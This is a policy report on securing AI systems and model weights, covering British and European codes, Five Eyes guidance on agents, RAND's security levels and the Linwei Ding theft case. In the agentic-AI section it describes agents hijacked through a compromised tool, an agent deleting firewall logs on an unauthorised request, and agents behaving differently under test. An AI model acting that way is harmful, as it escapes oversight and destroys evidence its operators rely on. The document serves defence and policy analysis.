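The guidelines follow an AI system through design, development, deployment and operation. Their main idea is "secure by design", which means planning for attacks from the start. Lindy Cameron, who then ran the NCSC, had warned that year about the danger of adding security to AI systems afterwards. Late repairs are especially awkward in AI. A developer who finds a bad example in the training data can't remove its effect from the finished weights as easily as a programmer can delete a bad line of ordinary software, and may have to train the model again.

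The NCSC aimed the guidelines mainly at businesses that build products on models hosted by an organisation or reached through an API. These businesses far outnumber the few companies that train the most advanced models, and are generally less experienced than them.

Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US homeland security secretary, described the guidelines as a historic agreement that developers must invest in protecting their customers. But only government bodies had signed them, and a company could ignore them without breaking any law. CISA (2023) called them "essential recommendations", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also read them as recommendations in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023).

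### The British code

DSIT and the NCSC then turned the advice into numbered provisions. They consulted on a draft from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses, mostly from organisations. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan, and between 83 and 90 per cent supported each of the draft's 12 principles. These figures cover only those who chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of what other companies thought.

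The result was DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), whose 13 principles cover the whole life of a system, including its disposal. It divides the work among developers, who create or adapt a model, system operators, who put it to use, and data custodians, who control the data. In the Manchester example, the company is the developer and a hospital is the operator. If the company discovers a weakness it cannot fix, it has to tell the hospital, which then has to tell its staff who use the system. Without this rule, each might assume the other was dealing with the problem.

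The code has only one sentence on the theft of weights, which requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. The same requirement applies to a start-up with a small model and a laboratory with one of the best models in the world, and each decides for itself what is proportionate.

One of the more specific provisions requires developers who offer an API to limit attacks through it, for example by restricting how quickly a customer can send requests. An attacker who wanted a million answers would need almost six weeks with one account limited to 1,000 requests an hour, but only ten hours with 100 such accounts. The limit therefore works only if the company can also spot accounts controlled by the same person or group.

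Developers who share parts of a model must publish a cryptographic hash of each part. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. A hospital that downloads the model can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If they differ, the hospital doesn't have the file the developer released. A match doesn't prove that the original was clean, though, and an intruder who controlled the developer's website could replace both the file and the hash.

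The code calls for developers to record at least the source and collection time of training data taken from the public web. If researchers later report that someone planted false text on a website during a particular week, the developer can check whether it copied the site that week. These records help only once someone has discovered the poisoning, which DSIT concedes is likely to happen after training "if at all".

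Most of these provisions use the word "shall", which DSIT defines as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". For the details to record about public training data, the code uses "should", which marks only a recommendation. A company must meet the "shall" provisions to claim it follows the code, but nothing obliges it to make that claim, and DSIT set no penalty for companies that don't adopt the code.

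### From British code to European standard

DSIT always meant the code to become an international standard. According to its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), it planned to submit the text to ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 900 members worldwide. ETSI first published a technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in April 2025. It then put the text through the longer procedure for a full European standard, which includes a public enquiry and a vote.

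ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). Its 13 principles are in the same order as those in the British code and have nearly the same titles. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the industry association techUK, traces the standard to both the 2023 guidelines and the code, and says the government will update the code to match.

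Companies are free to ignore the standard, but it places one firm duty on national standards bodies. They had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

A contract can make the British code enforceable. The code advises developers and operators to check that their outside suppliers follow it, so a hospital could refuse to buy a model from a company that didn't. Once a company has promised in a contract to follow the code, the hospital can sue if it fails to. A companion document from ETSI covers how to assess whether a system conforms, and both sides could use it in a dispute.

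A law can also give a standard more force. Under EU rules, a product that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to satisfy the law behind that standard, so a regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard must first appear in the EU's Official Journal. But Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no related directive or regulation. Two other European standards bodies are writing a separate cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) was still a draft in May 2026.

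The guidance that began in 2023 does not bind developers by itself, even in its most formal version, but other laws bind some of the same companies. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattack. Data protection law applies to anyone who trains a model on personal records, such as the hospital scans. In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a foreign buyer from taking over an AI company, which can prevent a foreign state from acquiring the company's technology that way instead of stealing it.

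### How allies write guidance together

The agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, often publish advice jointly. One agency leads, the others contribute, and each issues the finished text to its own public. Australia recently led the guidance on AI agents, which CISA released on 1 May 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* says that Canada "joined" the Australians and the other partners. The NSA used the same word when it released the text as one of its information sheets, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*.

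Australia's arrangement resembles Britain's. The Australian Signals Directorate is the country's electronic spying agency, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of it.

Joint guidance means that an international company does not have to compare five sets of advice. It also lets the agencies use lessons from secret reports without revealing which country saw what. But six agencies have to accept every sentence, which favours general advice and long lists. The guidance on AI agents runs to 30 pages and was the first that the five countries' cyber agencies wrote specifically about agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The guidance recommends well over a hundred measures but seldom indicates which ones a small organisation should take first.

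An agent here means a language model with access to tools, data and memory, and permission to act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the dangers of agents into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and the difficulty of finding out who or what caused a mistake.

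The part on privileges describes an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent sends them. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, while the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, because the attacker gets a trusted party to misuse its authority.

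In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to delete files and doesn't check whether the employee is authorized to request this. Firewall logs record which machines connected to the network, so after a theft of model weights they might be the best evidence of where the file went.

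The recommended controls would interrupt these attacks at different points. The organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs, and check its permissions again at each request. It should prevent agents from writing to the logs, and hold any request to delete records until a person approves it. In the purchasing case, the attacker would still have compromised one tool, but could have done little with it if the permissions had been narrower.

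The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during a test, and that the weaknesses of current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. For now, they advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

That advice is hard to reconcile with the guidance's opening, which notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An organisation that followed the advice literally would have to withdraw some of those agents. The term "low-risk" is also unclear, because the danger depends more on an agent's permissions than on its job. The guidance gives the example of a bot that books meetings and can read everybody's meeting data. The rule is still a sensible default, since an organisation can widen an agent's access later but can't take back a contract database that an attacker has copied.

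### The warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the same six agencies issued a joint statement on how AI affects cyberattacks in general. Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that the timeline "is not years, it is months". *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026) links the warning to how quickly these models can find and exploit software flaws.

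Installing security updates quickly matters because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the update repaired, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A company that updates its systems every two weeks is fairly safe if this comparison takes a skilled person three weeks, but it may be exposed for most of those two weeks if a model can do it in an afternoon.

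In the statement, the agencies ask executives and boards to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install updates faster, deal with systems that no longer receive updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. They admit that none of this is new. The advice matters to AI companies both because their models may speed up the attacks and because their weights are worth stealing.

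The agencies may have secret evidence for their timing, but they cite no incidents or measurements, so the public has to take it on trust. The forecast matters less than its tone suggests, because all five measures would be worth taking even if the change took ten years.

They also urge defenders to use AI themselves, less than two months after advising organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work. Defenders can follow both pieces of advice if AI looks for unusual activity and a person decides how to respond, but not when an attack moves faster than a person can approve the response. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate has since advised defenders to keep human approval for high-impact actions and give agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows.

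### Britain and the United States compared

In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the national cyber centre belongs to the electronic spying agency. The United States, by contrast, needed two signatures on the June statement, from the NSA and from CISA, a civilian agency in a different department. A British company can take most questions about network security to the NCSC, whose staff can draw on GCHQ's intelligence. An American company may hear from the NSA, CISA and CAISI, and has to work out how their advice fits together, but it can talk to CISA if it distrusts intelligence agencies.

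Neither Britain nor the United States is clearly more open. The series of British guidance that began in 2023 is public, whereas section 6601 lets the NSA write its guidance on theft and sabotage in secret for readers it selects. But Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. The NSA has to answer requests under the equivalent American law, though it can withhold a great deal. An American statute also sets out what the NSA's AI Security Center is supposed to do and how the agency's director could close it. British ministers created the AI Security Institute and LASR without an act of Parliament and could close them the same way.

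Neither the American laws, which impose duties on the NSA, nor the British code requires an AI company to guard its weights. The US government can still put more pressure on developers than Britain can, because most of the leading ones are American. It used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and its defence and intelligence agencies can write security terms into their contracts. Britain could restrict exports from a British laboratory, but it has little power over weights stored in the United States.

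Britain has made up for some of this by being useful to developers. The AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, and companies that want an expert opinion on a new model have reason to give it access. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. But testing a model doesn't show the institute the developer's login records or staff problems, which matter more for preventing theft. When the United States accused Chinese companies of distilling American models in September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued the advisory without any allied agency (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026).

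## RAND's security levels for model weights

The British code calls for "proportionate" protection of confidential weights but leaves developers to decide how much that is. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* had already offered a way to decide. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. An official can use the scale to ask a company which attackers it is ready for.

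*Securing AI Model Weights* offers the levels as a guide for security teams and does not say which level any particular model needs. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still train its model on poisoned data.

### The attackers

RAND sorted attackers into classes by the resources available for a single operation, such as money, staff, skill and existing access. The weakest class contains amateurs, along with more experienced hackers who attack targets at random. The next class contains professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or have no particular target. The middle class contains well-known criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped these dissimilar attackers because stopping any of them takes about the same investment.

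The top two of RAND's classes cover operations by states. The fourth class is for routine operations, which leading hacking states can each run more than 100 times a year. The fifth is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, with teams that build tools for a single target. The same spy agency can appear in both classes, so a company has to consider how badly the agency wants its model.

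### The 38 routes

To steal weights, an attacker has to reach them and then get a copy out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that can help an attacker do this, and groups them into nine categories.

| Family | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw in software that the company hasn't updated |
| Abusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
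| Undermining access controls | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login system |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten backup copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Working out some of the weights from the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a secret key from a computer's electrical signals |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park |
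| Supply chain | 3 | Planting malicious code in a package the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Attackers have already used the great majority of these routes, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

RAND asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each attack route against an average technology company with basic security. Their answers were converted to scores from 1 (low feasibility) to 5, which helped decide which security level each protective measure belongs to. If a route scores 1 for the three weaker classes but more than 1 for routine state operations, the measures against it first appear at SL4. Eight routes are feasible only for the two classes of state operation, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

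The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, the scores may understate the danger, but readers without a security clearance cannot check this.

### What each level requires

Each level includes everything required by the levels below it. The table gives a few of the measures that each one adds.

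| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and random attacks | Encrypted weights, a second step at login, software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys, a break-in test by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Few copies of the weights, no direct reading of them, two independent layers of defence |
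| SL4 | Routine operations by leading hacking states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should still protect the weights if every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the company has to treat the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. Higher security levels require more layers because a state may already know several secret ways to get past them.

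RAND defines the highest level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

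### Four ways in and what closes them

An attacker can steal an employee's password by emailing them a link to a copy of the company's login page. At SL1, the employee must also enter a code from a text message or an app, but the fake page can pass that code to the real one. Criminals have rented out a service that does this for $400 a month. SL2 requires a physical security key, which checks the address of the site requesting the login, so the fake page receives nothing the attacker can use.

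At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so an attacker needs more than one account. Someone who had taken over several employees' computers could still propose and approve a change overnight. SL4 therefore adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, so that other staff can notice the change and block it. Emergency access, which companies keep for lost passwords or legal requests, is the remaining weak spot. SL5 removes it for the keys that protect the weights, so if staff lose such a key, they lose the data for good.

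SL2 does not include measures to stop employees from stealing weights, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Linwei Ding, for example, copied Google's AI secrets while he worked there as an engineer. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. They send their work through software that uses the weights and returns only the results. This software is hard to design because a seemingly harmless program can leak the weights. If a program reported one weight per request, an employee could run it repeatedly until it had reported them all.

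SL3 also caps the number of people with more flexible access. Up to 100 may run their own programs on the weights with a limit on the output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Staff with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months. Colleagues can also help by spotting warning signs. In almost 40 per cent of employee thefts that ended in conviction, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a Defense Department study cited by RAND. At SL5 nobody may use the system alone.

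Loyalty is only a partial defence, because a foreign agent can pose as whoever the employee is likely to sympathise with, such as a campaigner for openness or someone who wants AI development to slow down.

SL3 gives a company two days to install critical security updates on staff devices and seven days to install them on the servers that run its services. Updates don't help against a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Brokers sell zero-days for $10,000 to $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study found that the median zero-day stayed hidden from outsiders for five years.

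A company can prepare for flaws it hasn't found by limiting what attackers can exploit. At SL3, it keeps the weights on dedicated machines and minimises the code that can access them. At SL4, it puts simple, specialised hardware on every outside connection, because a device that can't run arbitrary programs is harder to take over. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly supported this, though in 2024 the technology was immature on AI chips and didn't protect them against physical attack.

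A break-in at the password company LastPass shows how attackers combine methods of attack. They exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, though a fix had been available for more than two years. This let them record the employee's password and use it to open sensitive company files.

**Physical access.** An intruder dressed as a cleaner can swap an ordinary USB cable for a $180 one with a hidden chip that gives remote control of the computer. Attackers posing as night cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London installed devices that recorded what staff typed. Someone who can reach a machine may also be able to get past its encryption, either by freezing the memory chips and recovering the key or by leaving a recorder behind to capture a password.

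SL2 requires guards and a record of visitors. SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, with frequent searches for intruders and planted devices. SL4 bans phones and laptops near the weights and has staff remove USB ports or glue them shut. SL5 requires armed guards, and inspectors check the equipment about once a week for drill holes and replaced cables.

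Good protection against one route doesn't make up for neglecting another. A laboratory with armed guards and two-person approval could still lose its weights through a copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot to delete.

### How long a theft takes

A thief who reaches the weights still has to send them somewhere. A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte. Sending a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second. The slower connection would give the security team more than a week to notice the transfer and cut it off.

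A thief can steal a model faster by copying less data. A model often still works well when each weight is rounded to four bits, or half a byte. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", made up of partly separate networks, only some of which process any given word. The researchers warn that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

The last column of the table applies RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which caps the total data sent over all outgoing connections in a year at 5 per cent of the weights' size. For this model, the cap is 50 gigabytes.

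| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | Under the SL4 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, rounded to four bits | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 years |

Even the smallest theft takes years under this limit, and the model would probably be out of date by then. Because attackers can take shortcuts, RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size.

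A thief can avoid an alarm on transfers above one gigabyte by sending a terabyte of weights in slightly more than a thousand parts, and can get around a limit on each connection by opening a hundred connections. The limit therefore has to count all data that leaves, over months and across all accounts. At SL4, the hardware must also enforce the limit, for instance with a cable that can carry only so much data, so that an attacker who controls every server still can't raise it.

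One of RAND's examples for SL3 shows how hard it is to set output limits. Each approved researcher receives one gigabyte of output a month, and the company allows no more than, say, 50 such accounts. A single dishonest researcher would need 83 years to steal our one-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two and a half months for a quarter of the rounded weights. These limits may be too generous for a model of this size, although 50 accounts using their full allowance every month ought to attract attention.

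Strict limits also restrict honest users. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or some 260 words of plain text, enough for about 65 people reading at once at four words a second. If the company followed the advice to count the model at a tenth of its size, the limit would serve only six or seven. A company could spread its service over many protected sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but an attacker who got into several could take a different piece from each.

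RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, the doubters are probably right about a public chatbot with a model of this size. The limits make more sense for a research computer, which can run experiments for a week and return only a page of results.

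Limits on outgoing data can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. They also do little against distillation, because it relies on the model's answers, which the company sends out on purpose.

### What developers aim for

Some leading developers have adopted similar goals. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had tightened the protection of its weights against criminals and other non-state attackers with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. A company's announcement or policy is weak evidence of its security, because the most important details are secret and the company has an incentive to appear well protected.

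In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scale to the know-how behind models, such as training methods and design ideas. It lists 44 routes of attack and five matching security levels. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and limits on outgoing data are little help. RAND says most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

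### A draft standard for SL5

The 2024 report only outlines SL5, and a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn that outline into something engineers can build. In the talk *Security*, its co-leader Lisa Thiergart (2025) said about 40 people from across the industry were working "quietly" to make SL5 an option for American laboratories within three years. The group has since grown to more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

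The SL5 Task Force published a first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard contains 43 controls and adapts a general catalogue of security controls from NIST. It is meant to provide protection by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company can't arrange these at short notice. The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

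Under the draft, the weights stay in enclaves, closed areas that each occupy a single site. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* says a physical limit on bandwidth at the edge of the enclave should prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted media. Where a secure network connects two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device shouldn't expose it.

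The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* describes problems that remain unsolved. The group doesn't know whether AI chips that meet its requirements will be available in time. It is also looking for ways to train one model at several sites when large data transfers have to be carried on physical media. This is difficult because chips that train a model together normally exchange their results continually.

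### Section 1513: a duty for Pentagon contractors

Nothing yet requires a company to reach any of these levels, but section 1513 of the FY2026 defence act could change that for companies that do business with the Pentagon. It tells the Secretary of Defense to develop security requirements for the department's AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), whereas section 6601 asks the NSA to write guidance. The requirements would apply to anyone with a contract or agreement to develop, deploy, store or host that AI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?*. They would therefore cover a cloud company that only stores a model's weights for the military, as well as the model's developer.

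The law covers source code, weights, training data and algorithms, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*. It therefore covers more than RAND's original scale.

The Pentagon is to build the requirements on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. In its 2024 report, RAND included the measures of CMMC's highest tier in SL3 and expected them to be useful against persistent attackers other than states. If the Pentagon added little to these measures, its contractors would probably be ready for criminals but not for a foreign intelligence service.

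Congress set no deadline for contractors to comply. It asked the Pentagon for a plan with a timetable, and for a progress report by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and has only recently come into effect. At that pace the AI rules would take effect in the early 2030s, though the Pentagon may be quicker now that it can build on CMMC.

The Pentagon must also weigh the benefit of new requirements against the harm of slowing AI development, which gives companies grounds to argue against the most expensive measures. The law imposes no duty on developers without defence contracts, however valuable their weights.

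### Can a company reach SL5 without the state?

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, including a tamper-proof device that could run a large model without releasing its weights. Other requirements depend on knowledge that companies lack. SL5 calls for hardware from suppliers that well-informed experts continuously vet, and for counterintelligence support for key staff. Companies can hire former intelligence officers, but they can't read current secret reports about which suppliers foreign services have infiltrated.

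Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, later called for a national effort. He argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI is becoming part of America's economy, defence and critical infrastructure, and that AI models will themselves make weaker attackers more dangerous. If he is right, protection against states will matter to more than the few companies that states now take most seriously.

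A separate RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, gives a more hopeful view of what companies can do, saying that proven technology is enough to build such sites today. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. But these sites only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted entry. The study recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. It doesn't show that a company could train its next model or serve millions of customers under the same conditions.

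State help might not be enough either. RAND's researchers note that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, which supports the experts who doubt that any system can withstand a top-priority operation. A defence can still be worth having if it slows the theft or makes discovery more likely, since a state can give top priority to only a few targets at once.

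Security requirements start to slow research well below SL5. Much of the software that researchers use to find errors in a model, or to study its inner workings, needs full access to the weights and so breaks the rules of SL3. Some of that work is safety research. At SL4, popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so many other packages, and the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own. At SL5, researchers who need direct access to the weights would mostly work in person on an isolated network. Several people would have to approve anything that left the network, and nobody could connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault.

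The experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Security measures could also slow research considerably. If a review added one day to a three-day experiment, a team would complete a quarter fewer experiments in a year. A company that was the only one to accept this delay could fall behind its rivals, which is an argument for imposing the same rules on all of them or for using public money to develop faster ways of working securely.

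Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who wrote the draft SL5 standard, say that security rules for AI data centres must be "productivity-optimised". Their plan to prepare the buildings now and switch to SL5 later would let researchers keep working quickly until then. But it relies on a company recognising the danger at least six months before a state tries to steal the weights.

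## The Linwei Ding case and the work of counterintelligence

An employee whose job requires access to AI secrets can steal them without breaking into anything. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer mentioned earlier, did so for almost a year. He came from China to California in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for its AI data centres. Federal prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and the indictment and trial show in unusual detail how he took the secrets and how Google found out.

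### What Ding took and how he moved it

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for AI, along with the machines that hold it and the software that manages it. Two cover Google's systems for graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips it buys from another company. The other two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

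Ding took designs for Google's computing systems, not model weights. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to share the work and constantly exchange results. Coordinating them well can cut training time from years to possibly weeks, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. A rival with Google's designs would still need to obtain the chips and build the data centre, but it could then use the designs to train any model.

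Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. This probably helped him avoid detection, because security software often recognises a confidential file by its label or hash, and a new PDF has neither the original's label nor its hash. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to prosecutors' figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets on 2,425 of the pages.

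Ding was looking for work in China at the time. The Wire China reports that one company had rejected him because he lacked experience in GPU research. It also reports that he made his first upload in the same month as a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software that would combine thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

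### What Google's controls missed

Google logged its employees' file transfers, including those to Google Drive, and restricted the secret documents to people who needed them. Ding was one of those people, and nobody acted on his uploads for more than a year.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the company's security staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and had kept the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies, and Fuller closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty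 Of Economic Espionage And Theft*.

Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google received a tip that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Investigators then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Many file names matched Google's code names for its most advanced AI chips. A similar search on 8 December would probably have exposed him three weeks sooner, but Fuller had relied on Ding's word about what else he had taken.

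The company also had a tool for catching employees who lied about where they were. It sent an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while the same person logged in from another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge in California at his request. The tool should have caught this mismatch, but the indictment mentions no alert. Perhaps Ding had disguised the location of his laptop. Google discovered the trick only when investigators watched footage from the building's entrance.

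Two other warnings didn't depend on technology. The colleague with the badge knew that Ding was away and that he wanted to hide it. The day after the conference, MiraclePlus, the investment firm that ran it, published a biography that named Ding and described his work at Google. Anyone who searched for his company could have found the biography.

A company can guard against similar theft without watching every keystroke. It can hold large uploads to personal accounts until someone approves them, and check the past year's transfers whenever it catches an employee with confidential files. It can also check for outside businesses when people with access to its main secrets resign or travel for long periods. Staff need a simple way to report odd requests, preferably without starting a formal accusation. False alarms will be common because engineers copy documents for innocent reasons. Ding's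 lawyers said he took notes to remember what he had worked on.

### Theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with two crimes for each category of documents. Both crimes require a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Prosecutors therefore described Google's guards, badge readers and confidentiality agreements at length in the indictment, and had reason to present them favourably.

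| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know of it | No such requirement |
| Longest sentence per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Jury's verdict on Ding | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
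| After the judge's ruling | All seven convictions stand | Acquitted on all seven |

An instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls, such as a state-owned company. A private start-up isn't one merely because it is based in Beijing. Prosecutors have to prove what the thief knew or intended, but they don't have to show that a government ordered the theft. Ding argued otherwise, but Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that section 1831 contains "no requirement" that a foreign state sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

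The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, but the conviction lasted less than seven months. An FBI official had called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

The difficulty was that the charges covered documents taken between June 2022 and April 2023, while most of the evidence about the Chinese state came from the following autumn, when Ding met a state-owned company in Shanghai, cited national AI policy in a presentation and applied to a government talent programme. Such programmes offer money and facilities to people who bring research to China from abroad. In his application, he said his product would help China match the computing power available elsewhere.

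Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime, which would have put the theft and the government contacts in the same months. But Chhabria said the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a separate theft. One of Ding's lawyers said prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial with "a few sentences".

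On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The distinction between making money off a government and benefiting it is less convincing than the argument about dates, since a government that buys a supercomputer also benefits from it.

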